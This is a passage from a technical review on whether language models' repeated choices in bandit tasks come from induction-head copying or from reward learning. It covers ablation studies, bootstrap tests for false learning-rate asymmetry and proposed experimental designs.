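The same kind of self-reinforcement occurs in text without any rewards. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, gave it a sentence repeated up to 100 times, and measured the probability of each token in every repetition. After one earlier occurrence, more than 90% of tokens were more likely. Their probability kept rising with further repetitions, then levelled off. This happened even when the sentence was a string of random tokens. Consecutive repeated sentences make up only 0.02% of the human text, so the model was not just reproducing how often people repeat themselves.

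The effect was stronger for sentences with a higher initial probability, but in the game study in the previous section, likely moves became less likely after a record showed that they had failed. The two results are compatible because nothing in the repeated sentences indicated that repeating them would be a mistake. Xu and colleagues also measured probabilities rather than log-odds, which makes gains by unlikely tokens harder to see.

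In *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) attributed such loops to induction heads dominating the output and crowding out other heads. When they asked models to repeat a token up to 512 times, the models often continued far beyond the requested number. The paper's author withdrew it in December 2025, so it should carry little weight.

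Better evidence comes from ablation, in which researchers disable a component and observe what changes. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of 500 words in random order, then repeated one word from the middle. Several models gave the highest probability to the word that had followed it in the list, as expected from induction heads. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, that word had a probability of 0.0042 with one induction head disabled and 0.0002 with 100 disabled. In Mistral-7B, the probability fell from 0.043 to 0.014. Llama-3.1-8B had little preference for the next word to begin with. Disabling 100 randomly chosen heads usually raised the probability.

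But in the same study, disabling induction heads made Llama and the base version of Mistral more likely to repeat the current word itself. Ablations also tended to increase the preference for words near the end of the list. In a bandit task, such a change could raise the fitted stickiness even as copying from older trials declined.

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, partly separated repeating text from recognising patterns. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ten labelled examples and asked it to classify new strings, such as XHXH, which has a repeating pattern, and ZEWF, which does not. Disabling three or more of the model's 1,024 attention heads, chosen for their induction scores, reduced the share of patterned letter strings it recognised by about 76 percentage points. With more heads disabled, the model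 began to produce broken output.

Doan and colleagues also identified "repetition neurons", individual units that become more active once a text starts to loop. Disabling those in the middle layers reduced looping with little loss of pattern recognition, while disabling those in the last layers reduced recognition by up to 60 points. Doan and colleagues suggest that induction heads detect the pattern and then activate the neurons that continue it. The earlier *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found that these neurons and induction heads were concentrated in some of the same layers in Gemma-2B, but found no clear overlap in Pythia or Llama.

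Even identical repeated text can have different causes. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) collected loops that Pythia models fell into after ordinary sentences, then produced the same loops by showing the looping text twice in the prompt. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, two of the most active heads were the same in both cases, but others contributed in only one. After ordinary sentences, the model was confident from the start and many heads contributed a little. With the text shown twice, its confidence began low and rose quickly, and some heads increasingly favoured leaving the loop. Mahaut and Franzon inferred each head's contribution from its output and did not disable any heads, so these differences are correlational. They are still a reason not to infer an induction circuit from a long run of the same choice.

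### Copy suppression and copying by meaning

Some attention heads work against copying. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one in GPT-2 Small in *Copy Suppression*. When earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the context, this head attends to the earlier appearance and lowers the token's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. This copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output.

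The perseveration bonus in a bandit task might then be the difference between copying and suppression. If induction heads add 2 to the log-odds of the last choice and suppression subtracts 1, the fitted κ would be 1. Some fits to thinking models give a negative κ, which on this account would require suppression to exceed copying. McDougall and colleagues do not show that this happens, and for a model that reasons before it answers, a deliberate decision to try another arm is at least as plausible an explanation.

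Suppression also makes ablation results harder to interpret, because disabling the copying heads leaves the suppressing head with nothing to suppress. In the example, disabling heads that add 2 would change the log-odds by only 1. The change would be even smaller if other heads took over the copying, as they may. McDougall and colleagues call such compensation self-repair, and on a sentence-completion task they attribute 39% of it to two suppressing heads. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that the disabled heads were unimportant.

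Models can also copy meaning rather than exact words. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish token induction heads, which copy the next token, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. When they disabled the token heads most responsible for copying in Llama-2-7b, the model could no longer copy nonsense tokens but could still translate words. With 32 of these heads disabled, it paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have copied exactly. Disabling concept heads impaired translation but left word-for-word copying intact.

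If a bandit's arms are called X and Y, copying is more likely to happen through token heads, because the labels have little meaning to copy. If the arms are called "the red button" and "the blue button", concept heads could promote the earlier choice even if the prompt referred to it in different words. Rewording the history might therefore remove only part of the copying. The distinction is less clear for single-token words, where token heads may help with both kinds of copying.

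Induction heads also copy only some matches. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) compared sentences in which repeating an item can make sense with controls in which it does not. Induction heads in Llama-2-7b attended to the repeated item only in the first kind of sentence. Something earlier in the network evidently influences when these heads copy, and in a bandit task the outcome of the earlier choice could be one such influence.

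### Copying as a way of learning

The main objection to treating copying as the cause of perseveration is that an attention head might copy mostly the choices that had been rewarded. Its output would then depend on outcomes, and the behaviour would be a form of learning.

The order of the transcript makes it harder for a model to copy rewarded choices selectively. In a left-to-right transformer, the vector at A in "choice=A reward=1" cannot contain the reward, which comes later, so a head that attends to A gets no information about whether A was rewarded. An earlier head would first have to copy A into the vector at the reward. A later head could then attend to rewards of 1 and promote the choices stored there. This circuit is plausible, but it goes beyond the standard induction circuit.

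Matching on a longer context does not solve the problem. Before the next choice, the context contains the previous choice and its reward, for example "choice=A reward=0, choice=". An induction head that matches this whole string finds earlier losses on A and copies the choices that followed them, so it promotes staying or switching depending on what the player did before. Its output depends on the outcome, but it reproduces the player's earlier reactions whether or not they led to a reward.

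Suppose, though, that a head can use the rewards, and that it gives each winning trial m times as much attention as a losing one. It then contributes

log-odds added to A = g × { m × [wins on A − wins on B] + [losses on A − losses on B] } / { m × all wins + all losses }

At m = 1, the head produces a plain frequency bias. When m is very large, effectively only wins count. In between, the head contributes to both terms of the regression. With wins coded as 1 and losses as 0, the choice and reward weights are in the ratio 1 to m − 1, so a fit would show both perseveration and learning even though both came from the same head.

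Even a head that counts only wins can favour the worse option. Suppose A has won 3 of 12 tries and B has won 2 of 3. The head adds 0.6 × g to the log-odds of A when wins and losses have equal weight (m = 1), 0.4 × g when wins have four times the weight (m = 4), and 0.2 × g when losses have no weight. It still favours A in the last case because A has more wins, although B has a much higher win rate. Attention weights also cannot be negative, so a copying head can give a losing choice no weight but cannot count it against the option. A learning model fitted to such a head's choices would probably have a high learning rate for wins and a low one for losses, as in DeepSeek's reversal fits. The calculation does not show that DeepSeek contains such a head.

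Copying heads can help a model learn from rewards. In *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024) built them into a 20-million-parameter transformer that learned to imitate how a reinforcement-learning algorithm improves over time. The heads matched the current step to earlier steps with the same state, or with the same state, previous action and reward. In a game where the player finds a key and then a door, the model needed up to 27 times less training data than the original method. However, the model was trained for this purpose and is not a language model, so the result shows only that copying and learning are compatible.

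Language models seem to copy successes much more easily than they learn from failures. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) had models sort queries into categories and told them after each answer whether it was right. When the context contained all earlier answers, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B did not learn effectively. When it contained only the correct ones, both improved on all five tasks. On banking queries with 77 categories, showing Qwen a random selection of its correct answers raised its accuracy from 6.2% to 72.2%.

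Monea and colleagues conclude that rewards drive the learning, since removing or inverting them eliminated nearly all of the gain. However, in the successful versions the software had already used the rewards to decide what to show the model. A model that only copied its answers to similar queries would also improve then, and would fail when the wrong answers stayed in the context. The version with random selections still learned somewhat when it included wrong answers, so the models may have made some use of the feedback itself.

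### Signals of value and uncertainty

If language models also compute values internally, repetition could come from those values without any copying. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for such signals in Llama 3 70B. In their main task, the model chose left or right twice per episode, and the reward depended on both choices. It played 100 runs of 30 episodes, with random choices in the first seven episodes of each. Using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, the researchers found features that tracked Q-values and prediction errors.

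The feature that best matched the prediction error correlated with it at 0.58. Disabling this feature made Llama earn less and behave less like a Q-learner, while disabling an unrelated feature in the same layer did not make it behave less like one. In another task, Llama predicted a Q-learner's moves in a grid. It did better when the transcript showed the true rewards than when it showed random ones, so it was not only continuing the sequence of moves.

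Demircan and colleagues also compared simple models of Llama's choices, using a score for which lower is better. Q-learning scored 2,729, and a model that only repeated frequent actions scored 5,745, which is worse than guessing. This rules out frequency bias as the sole explanation, but not as a contributor. The weight on repetition was probably not freely fitted, because a free fit could set it to zero and so should not do much worse than guessing. They also did not test a model that combined repetition with Q-learning. If the scores cover the 4,600 choices that Llama made itself, guessing would score about 3,190, and Q-learning gave the actual choice a typical probability of only 0.55, which leaves plenty of room for other influences.

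*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small set of neurons that encode expected reward as a model generates text. The study did not use bandit tasks, so it does not show that these neurons encode a separate value for each arm.

The most direct intervention in a bandit task concerns uncertainty. In *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024) had Mixtral-8x7B write out its reasoning and then choose between two buttons. In 65 runs where both buttons gave 100 points on average, the model usually settled on one after a few trials. Raising the sampling temperature hardly changed this, even when it was almost high enough to make the answers unusable.

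Rahn and colleagues then measured the entropy of the model's choice on each trial, which is high when both buttons are about equally likely and zero when one is certain. They took the model's internal activity before each choice, subtracted the average for the run, and averaged the results across trials, giving more weight to trials with high entropy. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activity made the model explore more and express more uncertainty in its reasoning. The researchers conclude that language models represent uncertainty about their actions.

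The result does not show where the certainty comes from. Entropy fell quickly during each run, so high-entropy trials were mostly early ones, when the transcript contained few rewards and few past choices. The vector may therefore partly represent an early stage of the game. Adding it could weaken a learned preference, a copied one or both. Comparing trials at the same stage, but with different histories written by the experimenter, would help separate these possibilities.

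### What an ablation should show

To test the copying hypothesis, researchers could disable induction heads in an open model and measure how past choices affect its next one. The most informative measure is how much including a past choice in the written history adds to the log-odds of choosing the same option again. Measuring this separately for choices that won and choices that lost would distinguish four explanations.

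| Explanation of the repetition | Pull of a past loss after ablation | Pull of a past win after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads copy choices whatever they earned | Falls, and may become negative | Falls by a similar amount |
| Induction heads copy only rewarded choices | Little change | Falls |
| The model needs induction heads to read the transcript | Moves to zero, even if it was negative | Falls to zero |
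| Other parts of the model compute values, and it chooses greedily | Little change | Little change |

In the first case, ablation should help the model learn better, because copying no longer hides its response to losses. In the third, it should make the model insensitive to the whole history. This is a serious risk because pattern recognition collapsed in Llama-3.1-8B, so the researchers would also need to check that the model can still report what it chose and earned on a given trial.

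Researchers would also need to disable the same number of random heads for comparison. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), Llama-3-8B scored 67.3 at classifying repeating letter patterns, where guessing would give about 50. Disabling the 3% of heads with the highest induction scores reduced this to 50.0, while disabling a random 3% reduced it to 62.6. The difference was much smaller in the larger InternLM2-20B, which scored 62.4 with the induction heads disabled and 64.4 with random heads disabled.

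That study also tested a more selective method, blocking only induction heads' attention to matching tokens and leaving the heads otherwise intact. This reduced Llama's score to 53.2. In a bandit task, researchers could block attention from the final "choice=" to the earlier choices or, separately, to the earlier rewards. If the model copies choices regardless of reward, blocking the choices should weaken the repetition. If it copies rewarded choices through the vectors at the reward tokens, blocking the rewards should have the larger effect. Earlier layers may already have moved the same information to other tokens, such as line breaks, so finding no effect would be less informative than finding one.

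Changing the prompt is a weaker test that can be used on closed models. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) replaces the list of trials with a summary of each option, like the one that made GPT-4 greedier. An induction head then has no series of past choices to copy, so copying should decline, while greedy choice should remain or increase. But the summary also means the model doesn't have to calculate the averages, so only an intervention inside the model can establish that copying heads cause the repetition.

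## Tests that separate repetition from learning

A hybrid model removes much of the false asymmetry that perseveration causes, but Sugawara and Katahira showed this with unusually long simulated sessions. Fits to datasets of ordinary size need further checks. For a language model, researchers can also test for repetition without fitting a model, by changing the history and measuring how the next choice changes.

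### False asymmetry in hybrid fits

Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025), in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, tested the hybrid model on ten published experiments with two-armed bandits. The data came from 2017 studies led by Lefebvre and by Palminteri, a 2020 study led by Chambon, and Sugawara and Katahira's online experiment. Each participant made between 96 and 720 choices.

The researchers fitted each person's choices with a model with a choice trace but only one learning rate. They then used the fitted parameters to simulate 1,001 datasets per person in the same task. The simulated players perseverate but learn equally from all outcomes, so fitting the hybrid model to their choices should show no difference between the learning rates.

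The fit did find a difference between the learning rates, which the researchers measured in two ways. The absolute bias is the learning rate for outcomes that confirm the choice minus the rate for outcomes that contradict it, and the normalised bias divides this difference by the sum of the rates. For example, rates of 0.4 and 0.1 give an absolute bias of 0.3 and a normalised bias of 0.6. For the simulated players, the absolute bias was statistically significant in nine of the ten experiments and the normalised bias in all ten. The fit also underestimated φ, because it attributed part of the perseveration to the learning rates.

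Part of the error came from the original studies' fitting method, maximum a posteriori estimation. This method combines the likelihood with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each parameter value is before considering the data. The prior on φ was normal, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In one experiment, the average φ estimated without a prior was 2.43. The prior's log density is about 3 units lower at this value than at zero, which matters in a session of 192 choices.

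When the researchers simulated players with known hybrid parameters, fits with these priors underestimated φ by 0.29 on average and overestimated the absolute bias by 0.031. Maximum likelihood fits, which use no priors, underestimated φ by 0.13 and the bias by 0.013. For players with equal learning rates, dropping the priors reduced the false bias but did not eliminate it.

The remaining error arises because the tasks are short, and maximum likelihood estimates can be biased in small datasets. Vidal-Perez and colleagues simulated 4,000 datasets at each of many lengths, using Palminteri's task with both outcomes shown. The false bias shrank quickly as the number of trials grew but remained detectable up to about 7,000 trials, or about 100,000 with the narrow priors. With 4,000 datasets, even a tiny average error is statistically significant, so a study can be useful with fewer than 7,000 trials.

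Positive values of φ also cause more false bias than negative values remove. In a simulated group whose φ values were spread evenly between −10 and 8, with an average of −1, the hybrid fit gave an average absolute bias of 0.04. A group that alternates on average can therefore seem to learn more from confirming outcomes.

### The bootstrap test

Vidal-Perez and colleagues propose comparing an estimated bias with the bias that perseveration alone would produce, instead of with zero. Their test has five steps:

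1. Fit each person's choices by maximum likelihood with the model that has one learning rate and a choice trace.
2. Simulate 1,001 datasets from each person's fitted parameters, in the same task.
3. Fit the hybrid model to every simulated dataset and record the difference between the learning rates. Any difference is false, because the simulated players have only one rate.
4. Pool these differences. For an experiment with N people, draw N of them at random and take the average, and repeat this 10,000 times. The averages form the null distribution.
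5. Fit the hybrid model to the real choices and average the difference across people. The p-value is the share of the 10,000 null averages that are at least as large.

An experiment with 20 people requires 20,020 fits to simulated data. The next table shows which measures of the bias were significant under this test and under the earlier method, a hybrid fit with narrow priors.

| Experiment | People | Trials per person | Outcomes shown | Earlier method | Bootstrap test |
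|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lefebvre, first | 50 | 96 | One | Both measures | Both measures |
| Lefebvre, second | 35 | 96 | One | Both measures | Absolute only |
| Palminteri, first | 20 | 192 | One | Normalised only | Neither |
| Palminteri, second | 20 | 192 | Both | Both measures | Both measures |
| Chambon, first | 24 | 720 | One | Normalised only | Normalised only |
| Chambon, second | 24 | 640 | Both | Both measures | Absolute only |
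| Chambon, third | 30 | 360 | One | Neither | Neither |
| Chambon, fourth | 20 | 600 | One | Both measures | Both measures |
| Sugawara and Katahira, first | 143 | 192 | One | Neither | Neither |
| Sugawara and Katahira, second | 143 | 192 | Both | Both measures | Neither |

The number of experiments with a significant absolute bias falls from six to five, and the number with a significant normalised bias falls from eight to four. Only three experiments show a significant bias on both measures. Across all ten experiments together, both measures remain significant (p < 0.001), with an average absolute bias of about 0.1. People therefore seem to learn somewhat more from confirming outcomes, but many of the individual experiments cannot establish this on their own. The revised version of *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?* reaches the same conclusion.

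When the researchers applied the test to simulated players with equal learning rates, it correctly detected no bias. But with the narrow priors it gave false positives, because the first step underestimated perseveration and the simulated players repeated their choices too rarely.

The test may also err in the other direction and miss a real asymmetry, although Vidal-Perez and colleagues do not discuss this. If a person's learning is asymmetric, the model in the first step can only fit the resulting repetition with a larger φ. The simulated players then perseverate more than the person does and produce more false bias, which may hide the real asymmetry.

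A significant result also rules out only one alternative, a softmax player with a constant learning rate and a choice trace. Vidal-Perez and colleagues list other processes that could cause repetition, including learning rates that fall over time, random errors in the learned values, and updates to the unchosen option. In language models, greedy choice could also cause repetition.

### Behavioural signs of asymmetry

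Testing for a pattern in the choices themselves would avoid biased estimates, but most of the proposed patterns do not distinguish asymmetric learning from perseveration. In 2022, Palminteri and Lebreton suggested three, including a growing preference for one option over another when both win half the time, and a slow adjustment after a reversal. In simulations by Vidal-Perez and colleagues, perseveration produced both of these patterns. Language models showed similar behaviour in the stationary and reversal bandits, but this cannot establish that they learn asymmetrically, because perseveration could also explain it.

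The third pattern is a preference for a gamble over a safe option with the same average payoff. Perseveration reduced this preference in the simulations, so observing it would be evidence against perseveration as the sole explanation. However, the preference appeared only when the asymmetry was larger than is typical in people, and a player who likes risk would also show it.

The statistical sign Katahira proposed in 2018 is that a reward on the latest trial weakens the influence of the reward before it. In a stable bandit with payoffs of 25% and 75%, the simulated players with equal learning rates showed this sign at every level of perseveration tested.

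Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore designed a new task with four options. Two give 2 points on average and two give 1 point. At each average, one option is variable (standard deviation 1) and the other is steady (standard deviation 0.5). In the learning phase, players choose 50 times between the variable 2-point option and the steady 1-point option, and 50 times between the steady 2-point option and the variable 1-point option. They see both outcomes each time. In the test phase, they choose between options with the same average and see no outcomes.

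A player with a confirmation bias gives too much weight to high payoffs from options it usually chooses and to low payoffs from options it usually rejects. In a calculation with learning rates of 0.4 and 0.1, the player's value estimates for the 2-point options settle at about 2.55 for the variable option and 2.27 for the steady one. For the 1-point options, they settle at about 0.45 for the variable option and 0.73 for the steady one. The player should therefore prefer the variable option at the higher level and the steady option at the lower level. At an inverse temperature of 2, it would choose the preferred option in each pair with a probability of about 0.63.

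Perseveration predicts no preference in the test phase, because the player has chosen the two options about equally often. A liking for risk predicts a preference for the variable option at both levels. The researchers have only simulated this task, but it would suit language models if each model played many games. Each game would give only about one observation per pair, because an unbiased greedy model would choose whichever option happened to have the higher average in that game all 50 times.

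### Long runs and near-certain choices

Researchers can collect far more data from a language model than from a person. In the reversal study by Wang and colleagues, 200 runs of 250 trials gave 50,000 choices for each model and schedule. It would be reasonable to fit one set of parameters to all 50,000, because every run used the same weights, instructions and sampling settings. This total is well above 7,000 trials, although the 7,000 figure applies to one task and one set of parameters.

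Near-certain choices provide little information. A choice made with probability p provides p × (1 − p) units of information about its log-odds, which is 0.25 at even odds but only 0.029 when p is 0.97. So 50,000 choices at 0.97 provide about as much information as 5,800 at even odds. DeepSeek's published rates imply only five or six switches after losses in a run of 250 trials, and its fitted learning rate for losses depends heavily on those switches.

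Longer games add little once the model has settled on an option. Many short games with fresh options are more useful, and the 7,000 simulated trials were also divided into blocks of 24. If token log-probabilities are available, researchers can fit those instead of the sampled choices. One reading of each is enough to distinguish probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99, which differ by 1.1 in log-odds, while detecting the difference from sampled answers takes about 400 samples of each.

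Narrow priors are a greater problem for language models than for people. A model that repeats its previous choice on 97% of trials whatever the outcome needs a bonus of about 3.5, which the prior on φ used in the human studies penalises by 6 log units. A hierarchical fit estimates the group average from the data, so it should not pull every run's estimate towards zero, but Vidal-Perez and colleagues did not test one.

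Researchers can use the bootstrap test for language models if the simulated players play the task themselves. In the reversal task, the hidden state changes partly in response to the player's choices, so the outcomes recorded from the language model would not be valid for a player who chose differently. Researchers should also repeat the test with simulated greedy players, to see how much asymmetry and perseveration appear in the hybrid fit when the players have neither.

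### Weak dependence on rewards

Xie's simulations showed that a player's choices can depend on rewards even when a program that predicts those choices hardly uses the rewards. One of the predictors was a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, which made no choices of its own.

In the condition where only rewards drove behaviour, each player chose the arm with the highest learned value 92.5% of the time and each of the other three 2.5% of the time. Xie trained Llama and two types of smaller network to predict the choices without seeing the rewards. All of them did better than four simple rules, which based their predictions on how often players chose each arm, how often they repeated their last choice, which choice usually followed which, or a choice from several trials back.

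Among predictors trained with the rewards, swapping in another player's rewards raised the error by 0.19 nats per choice for Llama and by 0.46 and 0.08 for the smaller networks. The same swap raised the error of the rule that had generated the choices by 2.07. Llama had presumably learned to rely on the choices, which the swap left unchanged.

The increase for the true rule is large partly because the rule is decisive. If the new rewards change which arm leads, the probability of the player's actual choice usually falls from 0.925 to 0.025. A calculation from the published rule suggests that the leading arm changed on about 64% of trials.

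A model that predicts choices more accurately can still respond less accurately to a change in rewards. A simple Q-learning model predicted these choices worse than Llama, with an average error of 0.56 compared with Llama's 0.39. But when the rewards changed, the Q-learning model's probabilities moved more like those of the true rule, with a response error of 0.41 compared with Llama's 0.54. In a second task, where nearby locations had similar rewards, Llama did better on both measures.

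The size of the effect also depends on how the experimenter changes the rewards. In a separate set of simulated players, replacing a player's rewards with another player's raised the true rule's error by 2.06 nats, while setting every reward to 50 points raised it by 1.04 nats. Neither number directly measures how much the players relied on rewards.

To test whether a language model uses rewards, researchers have to change the rewards it sees when choosing. *PARL* (2025) describes a control in which a model plays with its full history, but random rewards replace the true ones. If the model performs as well as before, it is probably not learning from the true rewards. But a drop in performance does not show how much the model repeats itself, and the altered rewards also change its later choices and therefore its later history.

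### Adding one trial to the history

A more direct test changes a single past choice in the prompt and measures the log-odds of the next one. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, ran this test on 22 open models, although without rewards. Armstrong wrote "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured the effect on its answer to another, such as whether chess is a game. The "Yes" and "No" versions of the conversation differed in only one token, so the difference in log-odds had to come from that token.

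In a bandit task, the researcher can start with a history in which A and B have the same record, then add one final trial. That trial shows a choice of A or B, followed by a win, a loss or a note that the result was not recorded. The following numbers are invented.

| Outcome of the added trial | Log-odds of A after an added A | Log-odds of A after an added B | Log-odds of repeating, preference removed |
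|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 1.50 | −1.10 | 1.30 |
| Not recorded | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| Loss | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The last column is half the difference between the two columns before it. This removes any constant preference for A, which is 0.20 in every row. The two effects are then

repetition effect = log-odds of repeating when the result is not recorded = 0.60

outcome effect = ½ × [log-odds after a win − log-odds after a loss] = ½ × [1.30 − 0.10] = 0.60

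With equal values and no preference for A, the model would repeat its choice with a probability of 0.65 with no result, 0.79 after a win and 0.52 after a loss. It learns from the loss, but the repetition effect cancels most of its response to it. At temperature zero, the model would repeat the added choice in five of the six cases, and the researcher could not tell how much of that repetition came from learning.

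Researchers can compare these effects with the ones a fitted model predicts. Replacing a final B with an A changes the difference between the choice traces by 2 × τ, so the repetition effect should equal φ × τ. A player with a φ of 1.5 and a τ of 0.4 would have an effect of 0.60, as in the example. With rewards of 1 and 0 and one learning rate, the outcome effect should equal half the product of the inverse temperature β and the learning rate α, so a β of 3 and an α of 0.4 would also give 0.60.

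The unrecorded outcome is essential because it gives a learner with unequal rates nothing to learn from. Unlike a hybrid fit, the test can therefore measure repetition without having to estimate the learning rates. But other explanations remain possible:

- The model may infer that someone chose A because A was good. The prompt can state that a coin toss determined the choice, though the model may then no longer treat it as its own. In the fits by Vidal-Perez and colleagues, choices that participants only observed leave no choice trace, which is an assumption that this comparison could test.
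- The model may treat a missing result as a bad one. Several neutral messages with different wording would help to detect this.
- The value of the unchosen option may decay. If it falls from 0.5 to 0.4 during the added trial, an inverse temperature of 5 produces a repetition effect of 0.50 without any perseveration.

Learning-rate asymmetry is harder to measure with this test. In the example, a win adds 0.70 to the neutral value and a loss subtracts 0.50, which looks like faster learning from wins. But equal learning rates would produce the same numbers if both Q-values were 0.42, because a win would then be more surprising than a loss. The test can also miss a real asymmetry. Once the Q-value of an option that wins half the time has settled, wins and losses move that value by equal amounts even if the learning rates differ. The test is therefore most informative about asymmetry early in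 a game, before the Q-values have moved far from their starting point.

Adding one trial also reveals little about how the effect of repetition builds up. Adding one, two, four and eight unrecorded choices of A would show whether the effect stays constant, as with a stickiness term, or grows towards a limit, as with a choice trace.

### Reversing the outcomes

Researchers can also keep every choice in a longer history and reverse every outcome. Suppose A has won six of eight times and B one of four, and the model's log-odds of choosing A are 2.0. After the reversal, A has won two of eight and B three of four, and the log-odds are −0.4. Half the difference between the two log-odds, 1.2, is the part that depends on the outcomes, and their average, 0.8, is the part that stays the same when the outcomes are reversed.

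The average includes repetition and any preference for A's name or position. It can also include the effect of asymmetric learning. If A has won exactly half its trials, the reversal leaves its win rate unchanged, so a player with unequal learning rates overvalues A both times. The test with an unrecorded result separates these explanations better.

A reversal that does not change which option leads would have little effect even on a greedy player that relied entirely on outcomes, so researchers should choose histories where the leader does change. The reversed history may also look strange. It could show a player repeatedly returning to a losing option, and the model might infer that the player had a reason.

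### Attributing the choices to someone else

If a model repeats choices to stay consistent with itself, the repetition effect should weaken when the prompt attributes those choices to another player. Simple copying of the text should not depend on this attribution. In an invented example, an effect of 0.60 for the model's own choices and 0.20 for another player's would mean that 0.40 of the 0.60 depended on attribution.

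*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test with factual questions. A model chose between two latitudes for a city, received advice from a fictitious second model, and then gave a final answer. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when "xx" replaced it. Seeing the answer raised the log-odds of keeping it by about 1.2. When the researchers attributed the first answer to another model, the difference nearly disappeared (33.2% and 31.3%), which is evidence against simple copying.

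*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar pattern for moral judgments. Models adopted a position most often when the prompt presented it as their own earlier judgment, less often when it came from the user, and least often when it came from another AI. The effect was much weaker in newer models, so older results may not apply to them.

Attribution can also change how informative a choice seems. A model might follow another player's choices if that player seems to know more, or discount them if the player seems to know less. The location of the history matters too. Kumaran and colleagues put the first answer in the model's own turn of the conversation, whereas Wang and colleagues' bandit prompts list all earlier choices in the user's message. A model in the bandit task may therefore be less likely to treat those choices as its own.

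Small changes in framing can also have effects unrelated to who made the choice. Armstrong found that changing only the system prompt in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 reversed the sign of the attention heads' influence on the second answer. Researchers should use several wordings for each attribution and report all of them.

### Renaming the options

Wang and colleagues repeated their reversal task with the labels X and Y or W and L instead of E and V, and found similar learning, so a preference for one letter is an unlikely explanation. Changing the letters doesn't test for copying, because each option kept its name throughout the game and the model could still copy a label from its earlier choices.

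Swapping the planets' names just before the next choice would test whether the model is copying letters. The prompt would state that planet X is now called Y and planet Y is now called X. A model that copies letters should then favour the other planet, while one that repeats its choice of planet should choose the same planet under its new name.

Suppose the repetition effect for the planet is 0.60 before the exchange and 0.20 after it. If the two tendencies add, the planet contributes 0.40 and the letter 0.20, because 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60 and 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20.

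A model that overlooks or misunderstands the exchange of names would also seem to copy letters, so researchers should check that it can report which name each planet has and what each has earned. A tendency to repeat the same planet under its new name could still come from copying, because some attention heads copy meanings instead of exact words.

### Summarising the history

The researcher can also replace the names of past choices with descriptions, much as Gumaan did with failed tool calls. The instructions would define X as the planet with rings and Y as the planet with two moons, and the history would refer to the planets only by those descriptions. If repetition falls, the model was probably copying the answer tokens.

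Replacing the list with a summary of each option's tries and wins is a stronger change, but its effect is harder to interpret because the summary also makes the averages easier to work out. Researchers can separate these effects by comparing four prompts: a list with names, a list with descriptions, a summary with names, and a summary with descriptions. Even the summary with descriptions states how often the player chose each option, so a frequency bias could remain.

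### Combining the tests

Researchers should first simulate the planned task with three players: a perseverating player with one learning rate, a player with unequal learning rates and no perseveration, and a greedy player. They can then fit the hybrid model to each player's choices. If they can't tell the players apart from the fits, they can change the payoffs or introduce new options more often before paying for any language-model runs.

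The next step is to have the language model play many games and fit four models to its choices, with equal or unequal learning rates and with or without a choice trace. The bootstrap test can then compare the estimated learning-rate asymmetry with the asymmetry that perseveration would produce. A second test can compare the estimated φ with the values estimated from simulated learners that do not perseverate, including greedy ones.

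The direct tests should come last because they work best with histories taken from the model's own games. The experiments on failed and completed actions suggested that a choice the model would rarely make can have a very different effect from one it often makes, so researchers should test histories with each kind of choice and report the results separately.

Researchers can compare the fitted perseveration effect, φ × τ, with the repetition effect from the added trial. If the fit gives 0.6 and the direct test gives almost nothing, the fitted perseveration probably came from greedy choice or a form of learning that the fitted model lacked. If only the direct test shows an effect, the written history may differ too much from the language model's own games, or another parameter in the fit may have accounted for the repetition. If both agree and the weights are available, disabling attention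 heads can help show whether copying causes the repetition.

If a model reasons before it answers, researchers need to sample the whole response many times. The log-odds of the final token are not enough, because the reasoning may already have determined the choice. With 400 responses and a repeat probability of 0.65, the standard error of the estimated log-odds of repeating is about 0.10.

A report on such a study should include:

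- the model version, the complete prompt, the sampling settings, the amount of reasoning and the treatment of invalid answers;
- stay rates after wins and losses for each option, with the number of switches behind every rate;
- the equations, reward coding, starting values, priors and parameter limits, and how many estimates ended up at a limit;
- the perseveration effect in log-odds, and whether the term was inside or outside the bracket that β multiplies;
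- learning rates with and without the choice trace, and both the absolute and the normalised bias;
- the null distributions for asymmetry and perseveration, and the simulated players that produced them;
- how well simulations from the fitted model reproduce the stays and switches;
- the repetition and outcome effects from the direct tests for every wording, with uncertainty calculated across different histories, because repeated samples from one history are not independent evidence;
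- the results of checks that the model could read the history and knew which name belonged to which option.
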